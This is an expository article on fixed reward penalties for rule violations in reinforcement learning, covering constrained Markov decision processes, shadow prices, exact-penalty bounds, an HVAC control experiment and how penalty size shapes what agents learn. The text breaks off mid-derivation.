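# Fixed reward penalties for rule violations: why their sizes are hard to choose and how they fail as rules are added

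## What a fixed penalty for breaking a rule is

A fixed penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from a learning agent's reward each time the agent breaks a rule. The designer chooses the amount before training, and it stays the same throughout. Engineers have used fixed penalties to keep bridge-maintenance plans within a budget and to shape how video game characters move.

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$ (for a robot, its position and sensor readings), takes an action $a_t$ and receives a numerical reward. It chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training changes the policy to raise the average return. Many algorithms discount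 the return by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return.

Training relies only on reward. If breaking a rule helps with the task and doesn't reduce the agent's reward, training will push the policy towards breaking it. The obvious fix is to subtract from the reward when the agent breaks the rule.

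### The penalised reward

For an agent with $m$ rules, the penalised reward is

$$R'(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathbf{1}_i(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $R$ is the task reward. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_i$ equals 1 if the agent breaks rule $i$ at that step and 0 otherwise. The penalty size $w_i$ is how much reward the agent loses each time it breaks rule $i$. Training proceeds as before, with $R'$ in place of $R$.

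*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from work at the video-game company Ubisoft. An agent has to reach a goal in an arena. It earns a little reward for progress and more for arriving, and it must follow three rules: look at a visible marker, stay out of the lava, and do not run out of energy. The penalised reward subtracts one weight for each step on which the agent is not looking at the marker, another for each step in lava and a third for each step without energy. If the agent stands in lava for ten steps, the lava weight is subtracted ten times.

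Adding up the penalised reward over an episode shows what training maximises. Leaving discounting aside, and writing $J_R(\pi)$ for the average task return of a policy (its return before any penalty) and $C_i(\pi)$ for the average number of steps per episode on which it breaks rule $i$, the total is

$$J_{R'}(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,C_i(\pi)$$

A penalty size is measured in units of task return per violation, so a policy that breaks rule 1 once more per episode scores higher whenever the extra violation brings in more than $w_1$ of task return. Under discounting, later violations also reduce the return by less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 100 reduces it by only about $0.37\,w_1$.

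### Detector, limit and penalty size

To make an agent follow a rule, a designer needs a detector that registers violations and a limit, the highest violation rate the designer will accept. A designer who uses a fixed penalty must also choose its size.

Detectors are often simple in the simulated environments where researchers test these methods. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has detectors that output 1 when the agent hits a solid obstacle, exceeds a speed limit, touches the ground with a restricted limb or leaves the permitted region. Some of its other detectors give graded outputs, such as one that grows as the agent rises above a set height. A detector may contain its own threshold, which is easy to confuse with the limit on violations. In *CRAX*, the speed limit defines what counts as speeding, while a separate number, which the user can tighten or relax,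 sets how often the agent may speed.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei make the same distinction in Safety Gym, the software they released with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its environments output a cost at every step, which by default is 1 if the agent has done something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray et al. left out the limit on cost because they think the human designer of the system should set it.

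In the Ubisoft example, the designers wanted the agent to look at the marker 90% of the time, stay out of the lava 99% of the time and keep its energy up 99% of the time. The corresponding limits on violations are 10%, 1% and 1% of steps. The penalised reward doesn't include these limits, because it contains only the three detectors and the three penalty sizes.

A fixed penalty does not specify how many violations are acceptable. OpenAI's announcement *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each trip earns 10, each collision is fined 5, and the car can learn one of two policies. The reckless policy completes 20 trips a day with 6 collisions and scores 200 − 30 = 170. The careful policy completes 15 trips with 1 collision and scores 150 − 5 = 145. Training favours the reckless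 policy even if the operator can accept only one collision a day, because that operator has written the same reward function as one who can accept six. With a fine of 20, the scores are 80 and 130, and training favours the careful policy for both operators. The operator who could accept six collisions then loses 50 in trip earnings for no benefit.

The violation rate after training is thus a by-product of the penalty size, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper that argues against fixed penalties in deep learning. The benchmark *HASARD* (2025) illustrates this. Its agents navigate 3D scenes from images, and one of its baseline methods multiplies the safety cost by a hand-set scale and subtracts the result from the reward. Training with scales of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 produced a wide range of trade-offs between reward and cost. *HASARD* concludes that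 extensive manual tuning can find many such trade-offs but that the method cannot satisfy a given safety budget. That is a bit too strong, since at a scale of 1 the method stayed within the budget in some environments, and even earned the highest reward of any method that did. But the scale of 1 was chosen to give reward and cost equal weight, and nothing in the training aimed at the budget.

Writing the limit $d$ into the penalty, by subtracting $w\,(C(\pi) - d)$ instead of $w\,C(\pi)$, doesn't change how policies rank, because the extra term $wd$ is a constant that raises every policy's score by the same amount. The fixed penalty still lowers the score for every violation, including the ones the designer was willing to accept. To avoid this, the formula has to treat violations within the limit differently from violations beyond it. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on algorithms for safe reinforcement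 learning, describes penalties that are zero as long as the policy's average cost is within the limit. These penalties need an estimate of that average, which can't be calculated from a single step. They are also hard to size, because a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically matches the constrained solution exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such classical penalty methods from their criticism.

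### The constrained problem

A designer who has a detector and a limit can state the goal without mentioning a penalty at all: find the policy with the highest task return among those that keep every rule within its limit. As a formula,

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,m$$

where $d_i$ is the limit for rule $i$. The standard name for this setting is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an agent in an environment, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds the cost functions and their limits. It is older than deep reinforcement learning. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a unified treatment of a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput, that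 optimises one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others. A 1996 paper, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, had already studied the maximisation of one discounted reward under several such constraints.

The penalised problem and the constrained problem share $J_R$ and $C_i$, but the penalised problem has penalties $w_i$ where the constrained problem has limits $d_i$. The shadow price connects the two problems. It is the task return gained per extra unit of violation allowed at the limit.

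Ray and colleagues limit the average number of unsafe steps per episode, using a single indicator that covers all the safety rules. Roy and colleagues limit the share of steps on which the agent breaks each rule. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a limit of 1% of steps is the same as ten violating steps per episode. Roy and colleagues argue that indicators make limits much easier to choose, because each limit is a frequency between 0 and 1. When costs are on an arbitrary scale, a designer may not know what limit is reasonable. In earlier work they mention, researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to see what range the costs fell in.

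Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, stress that the limits in the constrained problem hold on average over many episodes, so a policy can satisfy them and still break a rule badly in a particular episode. They consider this insufficient for a chemical plant with a maximum safe temperature. A limit of zero is the exception, because a count of violations can average zero only if violations essentially never happen. The limits also apply only to the finished policy and don't restrict what the agent does while it is learning. Enforcing them also depends on how well the detector identifies violations. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost functions. They conjecture in reply that a cost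 function such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over from one task to another better than a reward function does. The objection applies just as much to fixed penalties, since they use the same detectors.

### Requirements and preferences

Whether the missing limit is a defect depends on whether the rule is a requirement or a preference. If it is a requirement, a policy that exceeds the limit is unacceptable however well it does the task. If it is a preference, the designer sets no limit but would like less of something and is willing to trade it against task return. A fixed penalty is the natural way to express this trade-off, and Ramirez and colleagues agree that penalties may be the better formulation in this case. They warn that a hard limit can draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem warrants.

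The same system often has both a constraint to satisfy and a quantity to minimise. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) suggests that, when controlling a heating system, treating thermal comfort as a constraint and minimising energy use is more straightforward than combining the two in one reward function. An occupant can say which temperatures are tolerable much more easily than how many kilowatt-hours a degree of discomfort is worth.

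Ray and colleagues argue that there is generally a saturation point past which fewer violations no longer make a system meaningfully safer. This is another reason to think that safety rules tend to be requirements. A designer can set a limit at that point, but a fixed penalty subtracts the same amount of reward for each violation on either side of it, so the agent keeps giving up task return to reduce violations further than the designer needs.

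Designers nonetheless often use fixed penalties for requirements, even ones as clear as a budget. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes two earlier systems that handled a budget this way. One scheduled maintenance for 200 bridges with the total life-cycle budget built into the reward, and the other subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever spending exceeded the annual bridge budget. The paper notes that the learned policy can still overspend if the designer has not tuned the penalty carefully.

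Ramirez and colleagues worry more about accountability. Raising a limit from 1% to 3% visibly changes the rule. Lowering the penalty may have the same effect on the agent, but it looks like routine tuning, so a team can weaken the rule without anyone noticing.

### The tuning loop

Since the reward does not contain the limit, in practice the designer has to apply it. The designer picks the penalty sizes, trains an agent, measures its violation rates and task return, compares the violation rates with the limits, then changes the sizes and trains again. The designer would naturally raise a rule's penalty if the agent breaks that rule too often, and lower a penalty if the agent keeps the rules but neglects the task.

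Designers can't calculate the right penalty size in advance. According to Ray and colleagues, there is no invertible map between the desired safety specification and the correct trade-off parameter that a designer could check before running the algorithm. Testing each size therefore requires a full training run. In Roy and colleagues' arena, each run took 3 million training steps, followed by 1,000 episodes to measure the result.

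Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the loop with a case outside reinforcement learning, in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. They started with one penalty size that left 25% of the parameters active and another that left 85%. They then repeatedly tried a size between the two that had come closest to the target, and needed five more runs, seven in total, to get within one percentage point of it. This case was favourable because there was only one requirement and the answer was known to lie between the first two sizes.

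Roy and colleagues point out that current reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy for a given reward, so a correctly specified reward can still produce the wrong behaviour. When a run fails, the designer cannot easily tell whether the penalty was the wrong size or the algorithm failed to learn the best policy. In practice, the designer has to find a reward function that makes one particular algorithm produce a satisfactory policy, and another algorithm may need a different reward function.

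### Why designers use fixed penalties anyway

The main attraction of a fixed penalty is that the penalised reward is a single number, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise it without modification. The extra work is a few lines of code that check each rule and subtract its penalty if it is broken, and each training step needs barely any more computation. Ramirez and colleagues argue against using the method for requirements, but they acknowledge these advantages and that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results.

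A fixed penalty also needs no model of the environment. Bloor and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with model predictive control, an established technique in the process industries that handles constraints explicitly but relies on an explicit model of the process. Such models can be slow and expensive to build. A reinforcement-learning agent learns from interaction alone, and a fixed penalty preserves this advantage because the detector only has to recognise violations when they happen, not predict them. Adaptive penalties, whose sizes the algorithm adjusts during training, also need no model, but the designer must state a limit.

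## How large a penalty must be to change behaviour

A fixed penalty works as a price: it changes what an agent learns only when breaking the rule costs more than it earns. Take an invented example. A robot carries parcels from a depot to an office, and the most direct route crosses a lawn that the robot must keep off. The detector registers a violation each time the robot steps onto a new stretch of grass. Suppose that training can produce four policies:

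| Policy | Task return per episode | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | 10 | 4 |
| Cut one corner | 8 | 1 |
| Take the footpath | 5 | 0.1 |
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 |

The footpath policy has a few violations because the robot sometimes strays onto the grass by accident.

With a penalty of size $w$, the four policies score $10 - 4w$, $8 - w$, $5 - 0.1w$ and 0. Without a penalty, the robot learns to cross the lawn. Cutting the corner reduces task return by 2 but avoids 3 violations, so it scores higher once $w$ exceeds $2/3 \approx 0.67$. Taking the footpath instead reduces task return by another 3 and avoids 0.9 violations, so it scores higher than cutting the corner once $w$ exceeds $3/0.9 \approx 3.33$. Staying at the depot gives up the remaining 5 to avoid 0.1 violations, so it scores higher than the footpath once $w$ exceeds $5/0.1 = 50$.

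Behaviour changes only at these three penalty sizes. A designer who trains the robot with $w = 1$, finds one violation per episode and triples the penalty will get the same policy. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 then removes nine tenths of the violations and more than a third of the task return. A real agent can choose among far more than four policies, so the jumps may be smaller and closer together. Each jump still happens where the penalty for a violation equals the extra task return gained from it.

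The switching points depend on the task reward as much as on the rule. If the designer doubles all the task rewards, the four returns become 20, 16, 10 and 0, and the switching points double to 1.33, 6.67 and 100. With a penalty of 5, the robot used to stay on the footpath, but now it cuts the corner. Smaller changes to the reward can move some switching points without moving others. A bonus of 3 for each parcel delivered raises the return of every policy except staying at the depot. The robot then stays at the depot only if the penalty exceeds 80, while the other two switching points remain at 0.67 and 3.33.

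### The shadow price

Suppose the owner of the lawn will accept an average of at most 0.5 violations per episode. Let $V(d)$ be the highest task return possible when that average is at most $d$. The slope of $V$ at $d = 0.5$ is the shadow price, the task return gained per extra violation allowed.

The footpath uses only 0.1 of the 0.5 violations allowed, and always cutting the corner exceeds the limit. The robot does best by cutting the corner in four episodes out of nine and taking the footpath in the other five. This averages exactly 0.5 violations and earns a task return of 6.33. With a limit of 0.6, the robot could cut the corner in five episodes out of nine and earn 6.67. The extra 0.1 violations add 0.33 to the task return, so the shadow price is 3.33.

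This equals the penalty at which the robot switches from the corner to the footpath, because both numbers are the difference in return between those two policies divided by the difference in violations. The same calculation gives the shadow price for every other limit:

| Limit, in violations per episode | Shadow price |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.1 | 50 |
| Between 0.1 and 1 | 3.33 |
| Between 1 and 4 | 0.67 |
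| Above 4 | 0 |

The tighter the limit, the more task return the robot gains from each violation it is still allowed. Above 4, the limit no longer restricts how the robot crosses the lawn, so relaxing it further adds no return.

A designer can work this out for the robot because the table lists every policy's return and violation rate. In a real task, the designer learns these numbers only by training policies. Finding the shadow price at a limit requires knowing how well the best policies on either side of that limit perform, and by then the designer has essentially solved the constrained problem.

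The shadow price also changes with the environment. Suppose roadworks lengthen the footpath and reduce its return from 5 to 3. The robot now gives up 5 to avoid 0.9 violations, so the switching point rises from 3.33 to 5.56. A penalty of 4 was large enough before but is now too small, although the rule and the detector have not changed.

### Rules that must never be broken

If the limit is zero, the designer doesn't need to match the shadow price. Any penalty above it will do. Let $\lambda$ be the shadow price at a limit of zero. A policy $\pi$ that breaks the rule $C(\pi)$ times per episode can earn at most $\lambda\,C(\pi)$ more than the best policy that never breaks it, because the shadow price never rises as the limit loosens. After the penalty, its score satisfies

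$$J_R(\pi) - w\,C(\pi) \;\le\; V(0) + (\lambda - w)\,C(\pi)$$

When $w$ is larger than $\lambda$, the right-hand side is below $V(0)$ for every policy that breaks the rule at all, so a policy that solves the constrained problem scores highest. In optimisation theory, such a penalty is called exact. Raising $w$ further does not change which policy is best, because a policy that never breaks the rule incurs no penalty.

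For the delivery robot the threshold is 50, and above it the best policy is to stay at the depot. This correctly solves the constrained problem, since every delivery carries some risk of an accident, but it is not what the owner of the lawn wanted. If the robot could follow the footpath without accidents, the threshold would be 3, and even a penalty of a million would leave it on the footpath. So whether a very large penalty is harmless, even in theory, depends on whether the agent can do the task without violations.

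*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this result for control problems in which the system must never enter a set of failure states. The designer subtracts a constant penalty when the system fails. Under the paper's assumptions, there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure and earns as much reward as is possible without failing.

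They assume that the system is deterministic, that rewards are bounded, that the system starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever, and that failure happens within a fixed time once it becomes unavoidable. The last assumption is needed because future penalties are discounted. A car's crash may become unavoidable well before it happens, and the car can keep collecting reward until then. If the car could postpone the crash indefinitely, the discounted penalty would shrink towards zero, and no finite penalty would be certain to outweigh the reward collected before the crash.

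The theorem describes the best policy for the penalised reward, but training may not find that policy. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration or numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They also show that the result does not generally extend to limits above zero, because only a mixture of policies can meet some of those limits exactly.

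Penalties that apply only to the excess over the limit can handle those cases. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a penalty in an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, solving a constrained problem at each step. They prove that the penalised and constrained versions of a step have the same solutions if the penalty factor is at least the largest shadow price among the rules. For the robot with a limit of 0.5, any factor above 3.33 would make the four-to-five mixture of routes the best policy.

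This method still depends on the largest shadow price, which Zhang and colleagues describe as unknown. Choosing a huge factor is also a problem, because each step relies on data gathered with the previous policy, and the worst-case error this causes grows in proportion to the factor. In practice, Zhang and colleagues rescale the algorithm's estimates of how good each action is to a standard range, and they find that one fixed factor then gives generally good results across tasks. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes the largest shadow price as intractable to estimate and, in a related algorithm, also uses a fixed factor of 5, which worked across its tasks.

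### Sizes that a designer can calculate

A designer who can't find the shadow price may still be able to calculate a number that is certainly above it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive such a number for deterministic systems. In their setting, a violation ends the task, and the agent loses $C$ at every later step. Rewards before the violation lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Once a violation is unavoidable, it happens within $H$ steps.

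The derivation compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before it starts losing $C$. An agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ at every step. Both discounted totals contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels out, so the safe action is always better if

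$$(1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H}\,C < r_{\min}$$

Solving for the penalty gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Doubling the rewards doubles this bound, just as it doubles the robot's switching points. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of steps that can pass between a violation becoming unavoidable and happening. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 10 steps, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of the violation. If the limit is 100 steps, the single penalty rises to about 173. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same 100 steps, $C$ must exceed 37,000 per step, because discounting shrinks a loss 100 steps away to less than 0.003% of its size. Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential dependence in their threshold.

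Massiani and colleagues' formula requires the value of the best safe behaviour from the worst safe starting state, which the designer usually can't compute. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by assuming the safe agent earns the minimum reward forever. Their bound is easier to calculate, but it may be far larger than necessary. The designer must also supply $H$, which depends on how the system moves. Thomas and colleagues didn't know $H$ for their simulated robots, so they tried 5 and 10 steps and used 10. Their algorithm also recalculates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, so the penalty isn't fixed.

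Randomness makes the calculation harder. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks that end either in a safe goal or in an unsafe state, where the designer wants to make an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. They derive a sufficient penalty for entering an unsafe state:

$$w > (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{K}$$

or the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is larger. Here $D$ is the longest time, on average, that any policy can take to finish from any state. $K$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. To find it, one takes every pair of policies, notes the largest difference in that chance from any starting state, and picks the pair for which this difference is smallest.

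Their example is a short chain of states in which each step gives a reward of $-1$ and the unsafe state is closer to the start than the goal. When actions always work as intended, $K$ is 1, and the agent heads for the goal only if the penalty exceeds 2. Otherwise it enters the unsafe state, which saves a step. If actions go wrong with probability $p$, then $K = 1 - 2p$ for $p$ up to one half. At $p = 0.4$, $K$ is 0.2, which makes the bound five times as large even if $D$ stays the same. At $p = 0.5$, the agent's choices have no effect on where it ends up, so no penalty can help.

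The formula is best read as giving a penalty that is large enough for any task rewards within the given range. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that every smaller penalty fails, whatever the task rewards are, but this is too strong. If the safe goal is closer than the unsafe state, the agent will go to the goal without any penalty.

Calculating the exact penalty needed would require knowing how every policy behaves from every state, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge is hard to estimate from experience. They instead use a rough estimate of the penalty, which the agent updates from the values it learns during training. In a small grid world with lava, the estimated penalty grew as they increased the chance that a random action would replace the agent's chosen action.

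Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) obtain much tighter bounds in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* by restricting the problem further. They consider deterministic systems in which an episode ends as soon as the agents finish the task or break the rule. If finishing earns a reward of $\alpha$ and there is no discounting, a penalty above $\alpha$ is enough, provided the reward has no extra terms to guide the agents and the deduction for effort is small enough that finishing is still worthwhile. The agents then lose more from a single violation than they can gain from finishing.

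When the aim is to finish quickly, Ni and colleagues discount later rewards, and a late violation then costs less than an early one. The penalty in this case must satisfy

$$w > \alpha\,\gamma^{\,t_c - t_{\max}}$$

where $t_{\max}$ is the time limit and $t_c$ is the shortest time in which the agents could finish if they ignored the rule. To find $t_c$, Ni and colleagues first train the agents without the rule.

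They tested this on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Training without the collision rule took 30 million steps. From this and a finishing reward of 10, they arrived at a penalty of 12.5. A penalty of 1.25 led to more collisions. A penalty of 125 prevented collisions, but the agents left more tasks unfinished and took longer. According to the theorem, penalties of 12.5 and 125 have the same best policy, so the difference must come from how the agents learned. The penalty was easy to calculate once $t_c$ was known, but finding $t_c$ took a long training run.

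### An experiment with heating and cooling

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested how well a penalty can replace a limit when a solver, rather than a learning agent, chooses the actions. They used the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one controller runs the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of many simulated office buildings. Each controller's score is a weighted sum of lost comfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower scores are better.

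Chen and colleagues built two controllers with the same temperature model and the same solver. Both use model predictive control. Every five minutes, each controller predicts how each possible action would change the temperature in each zone of the building, then picks the acceptable action that uses the least power. One has a hard limit and considers only actions that it predicts will keep every zone within its comfort band. The other may let a zone leave its band, but adds a penalty of $w$ to the action's power use for each degree outside it. $w$ is in watts per degree, so at $w = 1000$ the controller won't use more than about 1,000 extra watts to bring one zone a degree closer to its band.

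They ran both versions on the competition's 30 training scenarios, which combine six buildings with five climates and last 30 days each. They also generated 48 new buildings to see whether a weight chosen on the training scenarios would still work. All figures are in thousandths per step, and the comfort column already includes the weight of 0.6:

| Controller | Training: score | Training: comfort | Training: energy and carbon | Unseen: score | Unseen: comfort | Unseen: energy and carbon |
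|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| $w = 10^5$ | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| $w = 10^4$ | 8.48 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 11.49 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| $w = 3000$ | 9.14 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 52.97 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
| $w = 1000$ | 142.2 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 630.9 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

Even with the hard limit, zones sometimes fall outside their comfort bands, because the limit applies to predicted temperatures, which can be wrong. When no action can bring a zone into its band, the controller gets as close as it can and considers cost second.

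The largest weight reproduces the hard limit on both sets of buildings, as expected from the exact-penalty result. On the training scenarios, a weight of $10^4$ matches the hard limit almost exactly, scoring 0.2% better. At 3,000, the controller saves 3% on energy and carbon but loses about six times as much comfort, so its total score is 7.5% worse. At 1,000, it almost stops heating and cooling for comfort, and its score is much worse, at almost 17 times that of the hard limit.

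Chen and colleagues use these figures to estimate the shadow price. When $w$ falls from $10^4$ to 3,000 on the training scenarios, weighted comfort loss rises by 0.88, or 1.47 before the weight of 0.6, while weighted energy and carbon costs fall by 0.22. Each unit of lost comfort therefore reduces these costs by about $0.22/1.47 = 0.15$. The competition's score gives that unit a weight of 0.6, roughly four times as much, so keeping the buildings comfortable is well worth the energy.

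The 0.15 is an average over all the comfort lost between the two weights. The same calculation between 3,000 and 1,000 gives only about 0.015, because the first small losses of comfort save far more energy per unit than later ones. As with the robot, the penalty needed is highest when the limit is tight.

A weight of $10^4$ has the best score on the training scenarios, so a designer who tuned the weight on them would choose it. On the unseen buildings, it scores 3.9% worse than the hard limit. Most of this loss comes from a few buildings, and only 6 of the 48 score more than 1% worse. By climate, the score is 11.6% worse in Phoenix, 4.9% worse in Minneapolis and 3.8% worse in Fairbanks, but unchanged in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. A weight of 3,000 was only slightly too small on the training scenarios, but on the unseen buildings it makes the score almost five times as high.

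Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shadow price that varies between buildings and climates. The change in the weight required supports their explanation. Repeating their finite-difference estimate on the unseen buildings would not show a higher price, since it gives about 0.03 between $10^4$ and 3,000. But that estimate averages over about fifty times as much lost comfort as the one on the training scenarios, so the two aren't comparable. The tuned weight did not fail on the competition's own hidden test buildings, where it scored 0.01184 against 0.01185 for the hard limit, effectively a tie.

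The penalty can also beat the hard limit. Chen and colleagues rescored the training runs with less weight on comfort, which was possible because the controllers don't use the score. With a comfort weight of 0.2, the hard limit was still as good as the best penalty. At 0.06, the controller with $w = 3000$ did 1.8% better than the hard limit, and at 0.006 the one with $w = 1000$ did 28% better. The changeover is at about 0.15, the estimated shadow price. Below that weight, keeping every room within its band loses more on the rest of the score than it gains in comfort. Comfort is then a preference rather than a requirement, and the penalty only has to match the value the designer places on it.

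All of these results come from one simulator, and the controllers plan only one five-minute step ahead, with fixed rules for slower tasks such as warming a building before people arrive. Under these conditions, a designer who wants a requirement met can make the penalty weight very large. A weight of $10^5$ did not reduce performance and transferred to every set of buildings on which Chen and colleagues tried it. This works because the solver finds the best action for whatever weight it is given. A learning agent has to find the best policy by trial and error, and in the same paper a policy trained with a fixed penalty well above the shadow price never learned to keep the rooms comfortable.

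## What learning agents do when a penalty is too small or too large

A learning agent finds out what to do by trying things, and the penalty influences what it tries. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how the size of a penalty changes what agents learn in eight tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a standard collection of simulated safety problems. In four tasks, a simple robot that can turn and drive has to circle an area, reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding certain places and objects. Unsafe contact adds to the episode's cost. The other four reward simulated walking robots for moving fast but count a cost when they exceed a speed limit.

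For each task, Spoor and colleagues tried 25 penalty sizes from 0.1 to 10, with ten training runs per size. That makes 250 runs per task, each lasting 35 million steps and using about 23 processor-core hours.

These sizes are not in units of task return. At each update, the algorithm calculates one change to the policy that would raise the return and another that would lower the cost. It rescales the second to the same length as the first and multiplies it by the chosen size, $\lambda$. In units of task return, the penalty is therefore

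$$w = \lambda\,\frac{\lVert\nabla J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert}$$

which drifts during training even though $\lambda$ stays the same. The advantage is that doubling all the task rewards no longer changes the $\lambda$ a designer needs.

The right $\lambda$ still differed between tasks. For a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode, it was higher for reaching goals than for circling, and higher again for pressing buttons. It was lower for pushing a box than for pressing buttons, although Spoor and colleagues consider pushing a box the most complex of the four tasks. So differences in reward scale can't be the whole reason a penalty that suits one task fails on another, and a task's difficulty is a poor guide to the penalty it needs.

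Return and cost both fell as the penalty grew, apart from small ranges in two tasks where return rose slightly. Spoor and colleagues also picked a size for a limit of 10, which calls for a larger penalty, and trained ten new agents at each chosen size. The results show how much return the larger penalty costs:

| Task | Size for limit 25: return | Size for limit 25: cost | Size for limit 10: return | Size for limit 10: cost |
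|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 45.16 | 4.75 | 43.42 | 3.91 |
| Reaching goals | 23.80 | 25.48 | 5.80 | 8.49 |
| Pressing buttons | 3.79 | 14.11 | 0.28 | 11.39 |
| Pushing a box | 4.96 | 28.05 | 0.88 | 11.88 |

The larger penalty removed about three quarters of the return from reaching goals and over nine tenths of the return from pressing buttons. The tight limit itself seems to leave little room for these two tasks. Adaptive penalties that kept within the limit of 10 did little better on them, with returns of 6.62 and 0.47, so bad training is probably not the main reason for the loss. The return from circling barely fell, but the smaller penalty had already pushed its cost far below 25.

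Even after 250 runs, the chosen penalty sizes often missed their targets. Across eight tasks with two limits each, the average cost exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 cases, and in another seven the agents used less than 60% of the cost they were allowed. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the misses to smoothing the curves from which they picked the sizes. But results also varied widely between agents trained with the same penalty size. In the worst case, a simulated four-legged robot with a limit of 25 had an average return of −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697 across runs. Agents trained with adaptive penalties earned over 3,300 on the same task, and in one case they also stayed within the limit.

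*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar dependence on the robot in agents that adapt to a task from their own recent episodes, without further changes to their network. It tested eight fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 and, among those that did not clearly reduce the return, chose the one with the lowest violation rate. For a simple point robot that had to reach goals, this was a penalty of 1. For a simulated car with the same task, even 0.3 reduced the return too much.

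### Paying the penalty

If a penalty is too small, the agent still earns more by breaking the rule, so it learns to break it. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026), a paper on tutoring software, shows this in a simple environment where the software takes one action per episode. It can keep the student busy without teaching anything, which earns a reward of 1 and counts as a violation, or it can teach, which earns 0.6 without a violation. With no penalty, the software learned to keep the student busy in 99.9% of episodes.

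The two rewards differ by 0.4, so with any smaller penalty the best policy would still break the rule in every episode.

In a larger task, some violations earn the agent nothing, and these are the easiest for training to remove. With a penalty of 0.5, the delivery robot from the previous section at first wanders over the lawn at random and may step on dozens of new stretches of grass per episode. As it learns, its violations fall steeply, because aimless wandering loses reward and gains none. They then level off at four per episode, because crossing the lawn is still the best policy at this penalty. A designer who sees only the early drop might conclude that the penalty is working and that the agent just needs more training.

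### Passive agents and blocked exploration

If a penalty is too large, the agent may stop doing the task. For the delivery robot, staying at the depot is the best policy only when the penalty exceeds 50, but a robot that is still learning can become passive under a much smaller penalty. This is because training compares the things the robot can currently do, and at the start it can't follow the footpath.

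Suppose that an untrained robot that leaves the depot reaches the office once in 100 attempts, for a reward of 10, and steps on the grass three times per attempt on average. Leaving the depot then scores

$$0.01 \times 10 - 3w = 0.1 - 3w$$

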